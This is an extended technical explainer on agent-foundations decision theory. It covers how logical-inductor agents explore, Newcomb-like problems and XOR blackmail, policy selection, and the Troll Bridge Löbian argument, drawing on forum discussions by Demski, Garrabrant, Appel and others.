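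LIEDT and LICDT converge to the same behaviour if utility depends only on the action, in a way that is the same every day and for every agent, and no two actions have the same utility. Exploration keeps the probability of every action from vanishing, so under either rule the inductor learns each action's utility as accurately as we like. The agent eventually ranks the actions correctly and takes the best one whenever it isn't exploring. In the 5-and-10 problem, for example, the true utilities are 0.5 and 1, so the estimates are in the right order once both are within 0.2 of the truth. The theorem requires the utilities to differ because, with a tie, the order would depend on the remaining errors.

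The theorem is narrow, but the reasoning behind it applies more widely. An agent that has settled on one action takes the others only while exploring, so the two rules use the same evidence for those other actions. Their estimates for the usual action differ only if it yields different utility when the agent takes it while exploring. A fairness assumption rules this out: results depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Even so, there is only a conjecture for problems in which utility may also depend on the inductor's own prices for the actions.

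### How rarely can the agent explore?

An agent that explores with a fixed probability ε keeps losing utility even after it has nothing left to learn. In the 5-and-10 problem with ε = 0.01, it takes 5 about once every hundred days and so loses an average of 0.005 of utility a day. It would do better if the probability of exploring shrank towards zero, and its behaviour would then approach the best possible as long as no action does lasting damage. But exploration must continue long enough to bankrupt any trader that misprices a good action.

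An agent that explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n explores too little. The probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so the agent explores only about once on average, over all days. A trader with enough money can survive the loss it takes when the agent explores, and then keep the agent away from a good action forever.

Exploring with probability 1/n on day n still gives too few trials on some sets of days, even though the expected total, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ..., has no upper limit. That total is about 7 by day 1,000 and about 14 by day 1,000,000. But on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to only 1. A wealthy trader can bet against a good action on those days alone and lose only a finite amount. If the most important decisions fall on those days, the agent will keep getting them wrong.

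If the agent explores whenever a price falls below the threshold, it may never explore on such days. The discussion under Garrabrant's talk describes how traders could cause this. In its example, the agent can go left, which always wins, or right, which wins half the time. On a sparse set of days, a rich trader makes going left look worthless. A second trader keeps the price of "the agent goes left" slightly above the threshold, so the agent does not explore. With a fixed threshold of one cent, this would cost at least a cent a day forever. With thresholds of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, holding one share each time costs little more than a dollar in total. A third trader, whose losses are also limited, makes going right look slightly better than worthless.

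The same trick works against every exploration probability that shrinks to zero and is quick to compute, because a trader can always find a set of days sparse enough that the probabilities on those days have a finite sum. The agent therefore has to explore without limit on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. Other sets don't matter, because only efficient traders take part in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues define.

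Garrabrant's solution is density-zero exploration. Density zero means that the proportion of days up to day N on which the agent explores tends to zero as N grows. To achieve this:

1. List the infinite sets of days that an efficient program can recognise.
2. Give each set X a positive weight p(X), so that the weights add up to 1.
3. For each set, let Xₙ be 1/k if day n is the kth day in X, and 0 if day n is not in X.
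4. On day n, explore with probability equal to the sum of p(X) · Xₙ over all the sets.

Suppose the set of all days has weight ½ and the set of powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, ...) has weight ¼. Day 1,024 is the 1,024th member of the first set and the tenth member of the second, so the two sets add ½ · 1/1,024 + ¼ · 1/10, or about 2.5%, to the probability of exploring that day. Day 1,025 is only in the first set, which adds about 0.05%, so the agent is about fifty times as likely to explore on day 1,024.

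Within any set X, the exploration probabilities add up to at least p(X) · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ...), which is infinite, so no trader can rig the set forever. The probability on day n still tends to zero, because each Xₙ tends to zero and never exceeds 1, and the weights have a finite sum, so the sets far down the list contribute little. The combined probability is computable, but it must not be quick to compute, or a trader could use it to find the days when exploration is least likely.

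This calculation shows how much exploration the agent aims for, but doesn't guarantee that it happens. If exploration depends on prices, a trader has to enforce it. If the price of "the agent explores today" always stayed above the threshold, the agent would never explore, and a trader that sold this sentence every day would earn without limit because the thresholds have an infinite total. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) points out that this may fail if the market takes a long time to learn whether the agent explored. Until then, each share sold might still cost the seller a dollar, and these possible losses can grow without limit. A seller that keeps within a budget may therefore trade too little to earn without limit at such low prices. If feedback is prompt on some simple subset of the days, exploration still happens infinitely often on those days. A later note on the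 post calls the objection "Still right, just not that relevant."

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reaches a similar balance without random trials. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and a bid can exceed neither the promised reward nor the hypothesis's wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the actual reward. On day n, hypothesis number i also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n · i²). With this allowance, each hypothesis receives an infinite amount over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses on day n is about 1.64/n, which tends to zero.

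A hypothesis can save its allowance, so the method also works on sparse sets of days. A hypothesis that bids only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on still collects about 0.69/i² between one of its days and the next. With a plain exploration probability of 1/n, the chances of exploring on the other days would not help it. A pessimistic hypothesis with a lot of wealth also cannot block a good action, because a bid always supports the action that the bidding hypothesis recommends. In the 5-and-10 problem, a hypothesis that recommends 5 and accurately promises 0.5 bids at most 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends 10 can outbid it after saving slightly more than 0.5, and earns 1 when it wins.

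Oesterheld and colleagues agree that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor fails unless the agent randomises its actions, but they do not think a theory of rationality should require randomisation. Their criterion instead requires the agent to test hypotheses. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only after acting on it often enough to show that its predictions are false. They conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build an agent that meets this criterion.

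## What happens when someone predicts the agent but not its exploration?

An agent that explores can take an action either because it expects that action to have the highest payoff or because its exploration rule forces it to. In the 5-and-10 problem, the payoff is the same either way, so the agent learns the action's true payoff from forced trials. But forced trials can mislead the agent when others respond to what they expect it to do, because anyone can foresee a choice the agent makes every day, while nobody with similar computing power can foresee its exploration.

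### A reward for being expected to take less

Garrabrant shows the problem by changing the payoff in the 5-and-10 problem. The agent still takes 5 or 10 each day, but its utility is now

U = (action + 100 × price of "the agent takes 5") / 1000

The agent gets a little more for taking the larger sum, and far more if the market gives a high probability to it taking the smaller one. This is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. An agent that reliably takes 5 pushes the price towards 1 and gets about 0.105 a day, while one that reliably takes 10 pushes the price towards 0 and gets about 0.010.

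The exploring agent nevertheless learns to take 10. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and the agent starts out taking 5 on 99 days in a hundred, so that the price is 0.99. On a normal day it gets 0.104. On a day when exploration makes it take 10, the market has set the price without knowing that the agent would explore, so the agent gets 0.109. Taking 10 therefore looks better, and the agent starts to choose it. The market notices and the price falls, which lowers the agent's utility whatever it does. But 10 still looks better at every price:

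| Price of "the agent takes 5" | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The agent ends up in the bottom row, taking 10 on almost every day and getting 0.011. Its estimates are all correct, including its estimate of what an unexpected 5 would bring, but a single unexpected 5 does not change the price. Even if the agent reliably took 5 during an earlier period and got about ten times as much, that experience does not help, because the inductor already has today's price and treats it as a constant when comparing today's actions.

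The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent's opponent is about as powerful as the agent and does whatever it expects the agent to do. If both start out cooperating, the agent gets 4 whenever exploration makes it defect, because the opponent still expects cooperation and so cooperates. The agent therefore learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting and getting 1 each.

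### Which predictors the agent learns to respect

LIEDT, the rule that conditions on taking an action, provably learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is no stronger than the agent. Evidential decision theory, by contrast, is supposed to take only the closed box. Let p be the inductor's price for "the agent takes only the closed box". The predictor fills that box with probability p. A full box is worth 10, and leaving the second prize behind subtracts 1. The inductor has access to p, so as it learns, its expected utility approaches 10p − 1 for taking one box and 10p for taking both. LIEDT therefore takes both boxes whenever it isn't exploring. It would get about 9 a day if it reliably took only the closed box.

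The result reverses if the predictor always knows what the agent will do, including when it explores. When the agent explores by taking one box, that box is then full, so taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth nothing. LIEDT takes one box, and so does LICDT, which judges actions only by the days on which it explores. The behaviour of both rules therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee the exploration.

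Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who already knows they will make it. Reliably taking 5 in Garrabrant's example is not ratifiable, because an agent that knows it will take 5 can see that taking 10 would give it 0.005 more. Reinforcement learners can face the same difficulty. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a learner that estimates the value of each action from the rewards it brings cannot converge to a non-ratifiable policy, so more training would not make it settle on taking 5.

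### Blackmail by a perfect predictor

A predictor that does foresee exploration causes a different kind of trouble. In XOR blackmail, a disaster happens on 1% of days, and the agent loses 2 when it does. A researcher can predict both the disaster and how the agent would respond to a letter demanding a payment of 1. The researcher sends the letter if either the disaster will happen or the agent would pay, but not both (XOR means "exclusive or"). An agent that always refuses receives letters only on disaster days and loses 0.02 a day on average. An agent that always pays receives a letter on every day without a disaster and loses about 1.01 a day on average.

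Paying does nothing to prevent disasters, so causal decision theory refuses. LICDT, which is meant to imitate causal decision theory, learns to pay:

1. The agent receives a letter, and exploration makes it pay. Since exactly one of the two conditions holds, there is no disaster, and it loses 1.
2. The agent receives a letter, and exploration makes it refuse. There must then be a disaster, and it loses 2.
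3. The inductor comes to predict both results accurately.
4. On later days, when a letter arrives and the agent isn't exploring, it compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 2 and pays.

LICDT treats its exploration as a randomised trial, but the researcher foresees what the agent will do when it explores and uses this to decide when to send letters, so the disaster looks like an effect of refusing to pay. If the researcher could not foresee exploration, a disaster would be equally likely after a letter whether exploration led the agent to pay or to refuse. The agent would then learn that paying costs money and does not prevent the disaster.

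That proof assumes that the agent gets letters often enough to learn from them. An agent can still refuse the blackmail if it uses the probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it avoid any action it is nearly certain it will take. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and a disaster happens on only one day in a million. If the agent paid on at least 1% of days, it would pay in response to at least 10,000 letters for every letter that announced a disaster. On seeing a letter, it would be over 99.9% sure it was about to pay. The chicken rule would then make it refuse, the researcher would foresee this, and no letter would come. So the agent must pay on fewer than 1% of days.

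This saves the agent money, but it makes no sense for the agent to refuse because it is too confident that it will pay. Its probability of paying, given a letter, keeps rising to the 99% ceiling. If that probability is accurate, the agent still pays in response to about 99 of every 100 letters, but it receives only about one letter every ten thousand days.

In transparent Newcomb, the same mechanism makes the agent lose the prize. The agent can see into the large box before choosing, and the predictor fills it only if the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. So whenever the agent sees a full box, it takes only that box. If it saw full boxes infinitely often, its confidence that it takes one box when it sees a full one would approach 100%. But above 99% the chicken rule makes it take both, and the predictor, foreseeing this, leaves the box empty. Nothing brings the agent's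 confidence down again, as an occasional disaster letter does in the blackmail problem, so after finitely many full boxes the agent sees only empty ones. Other ways of exploring do only slightly better.

### Letting others foresee the trials

If the agent learns only about unpredictable actions from unpredictable trials, it could try exploring in a way that others can predict. A fixed schedule does not work, because the agent's own inductor can predict it too. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that on day n the agent instead decide using its inductor's prices from a much earlier day, f(n), and explore in a way that cannot be predicted from those prices. The early conditional expectations stay well defined, and anyone who computes for longer can predict what the agent will do, including when it explores.

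In Garrabrant's example, this reverses what the agent learns. The price in the payoff comes from day n, when the inductor has had time to compute the early stage's decision. If early exploration makes the agent take 5, the price is already close to 1 and the agent gets about 0.105. If it makes the agent take 10, the agent gets about 0.010, so the agent learns to take 5.

The obvious drawback is that the agent becomes less intelligent. If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, an agent on day 1,000,000 decides using the prices from about day 14. In games against other players, early exploration over single actions also leads the agent to learn the wrong behavior. Cooperating predictably in the prisoner's dilemma encourages the other player to defect, so the agent would learn to defect.

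### Exploring over policies

*Predictable Exploration* therefore proposes that the agent explore over policies, which are rules for responding to what it later learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy could set the agent's probability of cooperating based on how likely the other player is to cooperate. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than it predicts for its opponent. With the payoffs given earlier, an opponent that cooperates with probability q against NicerBot gets about 1 + 2q, so it does best by always cooperating. When two NicerBots meet, each raises its probability slightly above the other's until both cooperate.

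If early exploration sometimes made the agent a NicerBot, and its opponents could see this, they should cooperate, and the agent would learn that the policy gets good results. This argument has gaps, as the post notes. LIEDT and LICDT would defect against NicerBot because they take its forecast as fixed, just as they take the price as fixed in Garrabrant's example. A shrewder opponent might also refuse to cooperate until the agent adopts a policy that cooperates much more readily than the opponent does.

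Demski worked out the combined proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017). The agent first uses the early market to pick the policy with the highest expected utility, conditional on using that policy, or picks a random policy when it explores. The chosen policy then takes the full market of day n as input and outputs an action. The agent can therefore use what it learns later, but only through the policy it chose earlier.

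A test case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can calculate exactly what the predictor has done, so LIEDT treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. But if f(n) is small enough, the predictor can run the early stage and see which policy the agent selects there. At that stage the agent does not yet know what the predictor will do, and it expects a full box if it chooses to take one box. It therefore chooses that policy and gets the money. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time.

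Policy selection also refuses XOR blackmail. The early stage compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing before it has seen a letter. Disasters are equally likely under both policies, but only the first pays when a letter comes, so the early stage chooses to refuse.

All of this depends on f, and Demski offers no principle for choosing it. He calls the method "just a dirty trick". If the early stage comes too soon, its beliefs are still erratic, and if it comes too late, it already has information that spoils the choice. His example of the second problem is an agent that exists only because its creator checked that it would predictably plant flowers. Planting has a downside for the agent but is better than never having existed. The early stage chooses to plant if it is still uncertain whether the agent exists, but if it can already infer that the agent exists, it considers only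 the downside.

Richard Ngo later suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much too soon but give more power to a very early and foolish stage, so the trade-off remains.

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* describes policy choice in terms of links between the agent and its predictors. Unpredictable exploration cuts every link it can. This helps against an opponent in matching pennies, who wins by guessing the agent's move, but hurts with a partner who would cooperate if they could foresee the agent cooperating. An early stage that chooses among policies can keep the useful links and cut the harmful ones, because it can predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict.

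Another proposal, from *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, is an agent that doesn't explore. It compares several models of how its payoff depends on its choice and trusts the most optimistic one. This agent handles Agent Simulates Predictor correctly, but it may repeatedly press a button that shocks it, because some model always predicts that the next press will turn out well.

### A test for counterfactuals

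Even with early exploration, by day n the inductor has learned what the early stage did, so it again assigns negligible probability to the actions the agent did not take. What it has learned since the early stage is then hard to use in judging those actions. Nisan, a contributor to the same forum, isolated this difficulty in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), which replaces the inductor with a simpler model.

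The agent starts with a prior that accurately describes its own behaviour. It then makes an observation, which can reveal facts about the world and whether the agent is about to explore. For each action, the agent must output a probability distribution over utility. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility, but occasionally substitutes an exploratory one. The agent does well if it gets high utility and its forecast for the action taken is accurate.

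Two simple agents fall short. The first ignores the observation and conditions its prior on each action. Exploration keeps those conditionals well defined, but the agent learns nothing about the world from the observation. The second updates on the observation first. It then knows whether it will explore, so some actions have probability zero, and conditioning on them again means dividing zero by zero.

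A later version of the framework, which uses reflective oracles, contains an agent that avoids both faults. It infers the state of the world from the observation, forgets the observation but keeps the inference, and then conditions on an action. Since the state of the world is independent of exploration, every action still has nonzero probability. This agent gets the highest utility the framework allows. If ε is 0.0001, its forecast for the action taken on days without exploration is within 4% of the maximum utility, with a probability of at least 99%. Nobody has yet adapted the construction to logical inductors, and the framework excludes environments that respond to the exploration itself.

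Commenters on Nisan's post disagreed about whether exploration belongs in a theory of good decisions. One called it a hack. Another objected that almost every algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines, relies on trying machines that look worse. Someone replied that a gambler with many rounds to play gains information for later rounds, whereas an agent facing a single decision explores only to keep its conditional expectations well defined.

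### A reason to change the rule

An agent that foresees losses like those in Garrabrant's example has a reason to replace its own decision rule. Suppose it can install a successor before the market sets tomorrow's prices. A successor that follows the same rule will get about 0.011 a day, and one with a fixed instruction to take 5 will get about 0.105. Unlike a single explored action, installing a successor can change the price, because the market can read the successor's code. Even an agent that learned only from trials would find that the second successor gets more. The agent's rule therefore fails reflective consistency in the same way that causal decision theory does in Newcomb's problem.

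The argument works only if the agent cares about later days. In the standard set-up, as Demski points out, the agent on day n tries to maximise only that day's utility, so it doesn't care about its successors' utility.

The argument also doesn't show that the agent would stop exploring. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that it would, but the reason it gives is the risk of catastrophe. In Garrabrant's example, a successor that normally takes 5 and still explores on 1% of days gets about 0.104 a day, so ending exploration would add only 0.001. The other 0.093 of the gain comes from no longer using the payoff of an unexpected action to predict the payoff of a reliable one, a change an agent could make while still exploring.

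Policy selection is one rule it might change to. Demski thinks some form of stability could probably be proved for it. A policy that would otherwise hand over to another, equally fast policy could instead use the inductor to predict what the other would do, and do that. He does not find this fully satisfying, because the early stage fixes the policy permanently. An agent that kept thinking about which policy to use might still come to prefer a different one.

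## Can an environment that punishes exploration defeat the agent?

Policy selection lets others foresee the agent's exploration, which avoids many of the problems caused by unpredictable trials. It does not help against an opponent who responds to the exploration itself. Sam Eisenstat devised a decision problem with such an opponent, and Demski wrote it up in *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. A troll who knows the agent's code will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Expecting crossing to be the better choice is a good reason. Bad reasons include a contradiction in the agent's axioms, the chicken rule and exploration.

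Several kinds of agent prove that crossing would be a disaster and stay where they are, even though it seems they could cross safely.

### The example behind the story

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is a choice between two actions, with no troll. Action 2 gives a reward of 5. Action 1 gives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so gives 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic would expect action 1 to give 10, but Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

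To see why, suppose that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. It must have found its proof to take action 1, so the axioms prove that action 1 pays 10. They also prove that the agent takes action 1, since this follows from running its code, and so they prove that it gets 10. But it gets 10 only if the axioms are consistent, so the axioms prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms can do that, so the agent could not have gotten 10.

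Eisenstat objects to one step, the inference from the action to the success of the proof search. The search causes the action, so this inference goes from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it is not what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1.

In Demski's first version of Troll Bridge, the agent likewise acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the axioms are inconsistent. Demski accepts that this agent doesn't cross, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent, and objects only to its certainty that the bridge would blow up. An agent with probabilities should do better, since it can weigh a small risk of inconsistency against a gain of 10.

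### The proof for an agent that weighs risks

Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 1 to every sentence it can prove and probability 0 to every sentence it can refute. It follows the first of these rules that applies:

- If the probability that it crosses is 0, it crosses.
- If the probability that it stays is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if there is a tie.

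The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, meaning that it gave crossing a probability of 0. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that X has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent did not cross because crossing had the higher expected utility. Given the proof of X, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So it crossed because of the chicken rule.
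4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if X has a proof, X is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and the troll, so the axioms can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove X.
7. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing, and stays.

If the axioms are sound, the chicken rule never makes the agent cross, so the troll would never have blown up the bridge. X is true only because the agent does not cross, just as the spurious sentence in the 5-and-10 problem is true only because the agent does not take the ten.

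The chicken rule was meant to prevent such proofs. It works in the 5-and-10 problem because the spurious sentence would conflict with a genuine proof that taking 10 pays 10. In Troll Bridge, X has no genuine proof to conflict with. To prove that crossing pays 10, the axioms would have to prove that the chicken rule never makes the agent cross, which means proving that they never refute "the agent crosses". Inconsistent axioms refute every sentence, so the axioms would be proving their own consistency.

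The size of the loss hardly matters, because step 3 requires only that a destroyed bridge be worse than staying. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. The agent has a proof of X, so supposing it crosses, it gives the explosion probability 1, however unlikely it thought a contradiction in its axioms was. An agent that instead weighed the risk of so small a loss against a gain of 10 would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that the bridge would blow up.

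Stuart Armstrong raised two objections to the proof-based version. The first was that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default. Demski replied that the proof works again if the troll counts crossing by default as another bad reason. The same change handles a probabilistic agent that breaks ties by crossing. Armstrong's second objection was that Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The argument above avoids this problem by dropping both suppositions before it uses the theorem.

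### When the troll punishes exploration

In this version, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. On a small fraction of rounds it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. On the others it uses the same rules as before, except that it breaks ties at random. An agent that sometimes crosses regardless of its beliefs would normally find out that the bridge is safe, but the troll punishes exploration too, because exploring is not a good reason to cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if the axioms are inconsistent.

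Only step 3 changes. If X is provable for a given round and the agent still crosses, then either it was exploring or the axioms are inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, so X is true if it is provable, and X again follows by Löb's theorem.

Exploration now makes matters worse, because it provides real evidence for the agent's conclusion. Suppose the agent explores on 2% of rounds and crosses on 1%. The bridge blows up each time, and the agent loses an average of 0.1 a round. If it also crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would gain an average of 9.7 a round. But it never crosses on a round when the bridge would hold, so all its experience is consistent with the proof.

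### What an agent built on a logical inductor would do

Demski states that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor also fails eventually. It may cross safely "for a long time", collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this case. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches one for a closely related agent, but Demski says he had not checked the sketch in detail.

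In the sketch, staying is worth 5 and crossing is worth 10, or 0 if the agent is exploring. The agent chooses its policy using prices from an early day f(n). If it uses the prices of day n instead, the argument becomes one about the ordinary exploring agent:

1. Suppose that by day n the deductive process has published a proof that crossing on day n yields 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on day n.
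3. If n is large enough, the market respects the proof, so the agent expects about 0 from crossing and about 5 from staying. It must therefore have crossed because it was exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is 0.
5. So for large enough n, if such a proof appears in time, its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, the conclusion is true for all such n, and the agent stays except when it explores.

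Exploration helps make step 3 work. It keeps the probability of crossing from approaching zero, so a proof that crossing yields 0 can lower the conditional expectation.

Policy selection only delays the failure. A slowly growing f keeps the proof out of the early market for longer, but f must keep growing for the agent to improve, so the early market eventually contains the proof.

One weak point in the reconstruction is that the proof has to appear by day n, so the argument needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Demski told a commenter that such a version can be made to work, but agreed that it takes extra assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof in time.

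The other weak point is step 3, which assumes that market prices promptly reflect any such proof. Paul Christiano doubted the sketch and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski answered that some inductors set the price of a sentence to 1 as soon as it is proved, which would eliminate the trader immediately. He conceded that the argument might fail for an inductor whose prices approach 1 quickly but are not set to 1 at once.

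Alex Appel, who wrote *Musings on Exploration*, found in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) that the standard algorithm probably fails as well. That algorithm limits a trader's bets by how much the trader could still lose. Buying shares in a sentence that already has a proof carries no risk, so the limit does not apply. A small trader can wait for the proof and then buy as many shares as it can name, which outweighs even a very rich trader on the other side. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore make the agent refuse to cross, as the Löbian argument requires. Demski's claim is plausible for both kinds of inductor, but neither he nor Appel gives a complete proof.

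The same loophole affects Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example, in which a wealthy trader keeps the agent from ever taking 10. If a proof that taking 10 yields utility 1 appears before the day's trading, a small trader can bet on it without limit and overwhelm the wealthy one. Appel therefore considers Garrabrant's argument invalid for the standard algorithm. The example can still work if the proof arrives too late, or if the inductor caps the size of bets.

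### Two kinds of misleading proof

Demski calls the result a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule can reject a good action because of a spurious proof, as in the 5-and-10 problem, but adding the rule can make it reject a good action because of the proof in Troll Bridge. He would not simply drop the rule, since ordinary spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. A replacement would need another way to prevent spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of what an action would lead to even when it follows logically that the agent won't take it.

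Some readers see no mistake in the agent's reasoning. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* summarized it roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, which means I'm inconsistent and the bridge will blow up.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that putting their queen in danger would let them checkmate in four moves. They then reason that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, and that the move is therefore bad. This is circular if they think it a poor player's move only because they expect to bungle what follows. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly, because it can't prove that crossing is safe and so has a separate reason never to cross. He did not concede this for the probabilistic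 agent, which could take a calculated risk and has no such reason to think crossing foolish.

### Is the troll unfair?

Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that nobody should expect an agent to do well here. Randomised trials are a powerful way to learn what causes what, and the troll makes the result depend on whether the agent is running one. He thinks a similar troll could defeat almost any method of exploring:

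- If the agent tries actions at random, the troll blows up the bridge whenever it randomises.
- Some methods overestimate untried actions and occasionally return to neglected ones. The troll can defeat such an agent if it starts with a very low estimate of crossing and the bridge blows up when it explores.
- If the agent gives actions extra credit for what it might learn from them, the troll blows up the bridge when that credit is high enough.

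Appel at first made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This method has no separate exploration rule for the troll to detect. After a commenter pointed out that Thompson sampling still randomises, Appel accepted that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action. He suspects that even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought of trying something unusual.

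This reply does not block any step of the proof, but it gives a good reason not to blame the agent for failing when the troll punishes actual trials. It is less convincing for the probabilistic agent that never explores at random. If that agent's axioms are sound, its chicken rule never makes it cross, so the troll has no trials to punish, yet the agent still refuses to cross.

One could still call that version unfair because its payoff depends on how the agent reached its decision. This objection doesn't apply to Eisenstat's original example, where the payoff depends only on the action and on whether arithmetic is consistent.

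Demski distinguishes Troll Bridge from the problem of a simple reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning and is punished whenever it experiments. If the learner starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing, every trial confirms that estimate. If it starts with a high estimate, it crosses at once, gets 10, and keeps crossing. The learner's behavior therefore depends on its starting beliefs, whereas the Löbian proof stops an agent from crossing however confident it was at first.

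A harsher troll could also blow up the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings. Then no learner could ever cross safely, because it would need a safe crossing to start the record, but staying put would not be a mistake. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski turns these cases into two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must fail regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could cross safely if it chose to.

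These tests don't affect the proof, but they weaken the charge of unfairness. Appel's variants show that a troll can trap many kinds of explorer, though some variants require the agent to start out pessimistic, which the Löbian argument does not. Demski does not expect real agents to meet many trolls, and says the problem "isn't exactly high on my list of concerns". He uses it to test theories of counterfactuals because a theory's implications are easier to see in simple cases than in realistic ones.

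### Stopping before the proof

One commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking about the bridge before it found the proof. This would prevent step 7, in which the agent acts on the proof, without changing steps 1 to 6. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs were still unreliable. It would also need a way to tell which thoughts were dangerous, and if it avoided a useful one, it might never find out.

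The commenter also proposed letting the agent discover the proof and then return to its earlier state of mind. But if it restored that state exactly, it would find the proof again. If it marked the line of thought as forbidden, it might work out from the mark what it had forgotten.

### An inductor that can disbelieve a proof

Appel's modified inductor blocks the argument at step 3, where a proof that crossing is bad makes the agent expect a bad result. It uses each trader's budget to cap how many shares the trader can buy or sell, even when the sentence has been proved. This stops a trader with little money from overwhelming a rich one by betting without limit on a proved sentence.

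Appel adds a rich trader, the enforcer, to keep the agent crossing. In his version, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0. The enforcer starts trading once the estimate for staying has settled near 0.5. It then buys bets on a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and spends all its money if necessary to keep the price above 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks better than staying, and the agent crosses.

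The enforcer should stay rich because its bets are profitable on average. If one crossing in a hundred is due to exploration, a bet that costs 51 cents pays a dollar 99 times out of 100, so the enforcer gains an average of 48 cents per bet from the other traders. With a large enough starting budget, it is very unlikely to go broke.

A proof that crossing is bad would therefore not stop this agent from crossing safely, so we cannot prove from the axioms that if such a proof exists, its conclusion is true. So Löb's theorem does not apply, and no proof that the bridge would blow up ever appears.

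The result depends on two assumptions that Appel did not prove. The first is that news of explosions does not reach the market systematically earlier than news of safe crossings. The second, a version of the gambler's ruin theorem for two players with different bankrolls, is roughly that the player with the worse odds will almost certainly never catch up with a much richer opponent. Appel is extremely confident of this.

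The modified algorithm is also no longer a logical inductor, because an efficient trader can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on proved sentences. Appel says that it still keeps all the good properties proved in *Logical Induction*, since the traders used in those proofs don't need such large bets.

Appel calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution to abandon exploration steps. The designer has to know that crossing is good to put an enforcer on the right side. The cap would also protect a rich trader on the wrong side, at least until exploration ruined that trader. Demski accepts that a looser relationship with logic can block the proof, but considers this unprincipled. Correcting a price that conflicts with a proof is "free money", so every ordinary standard for good beliefs favours it, but here it makes the agent's decisions much worse.

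### Counterfactuals that agree with conditionals only in practice

Demski's own proposal keeps the agent's respect for proofs but changes how it chooses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the agent has a conditional expectation and a separate counterfactual expectation for each action, and it acts on the counterfactual one. He argues that the two should not differ in practice, because anyone could then offer the agent a set of bets that guaranteed it a loss. But he sees no need for them to agree in a merely hypothetical situation, such as the one supposed in the Löbian proof.

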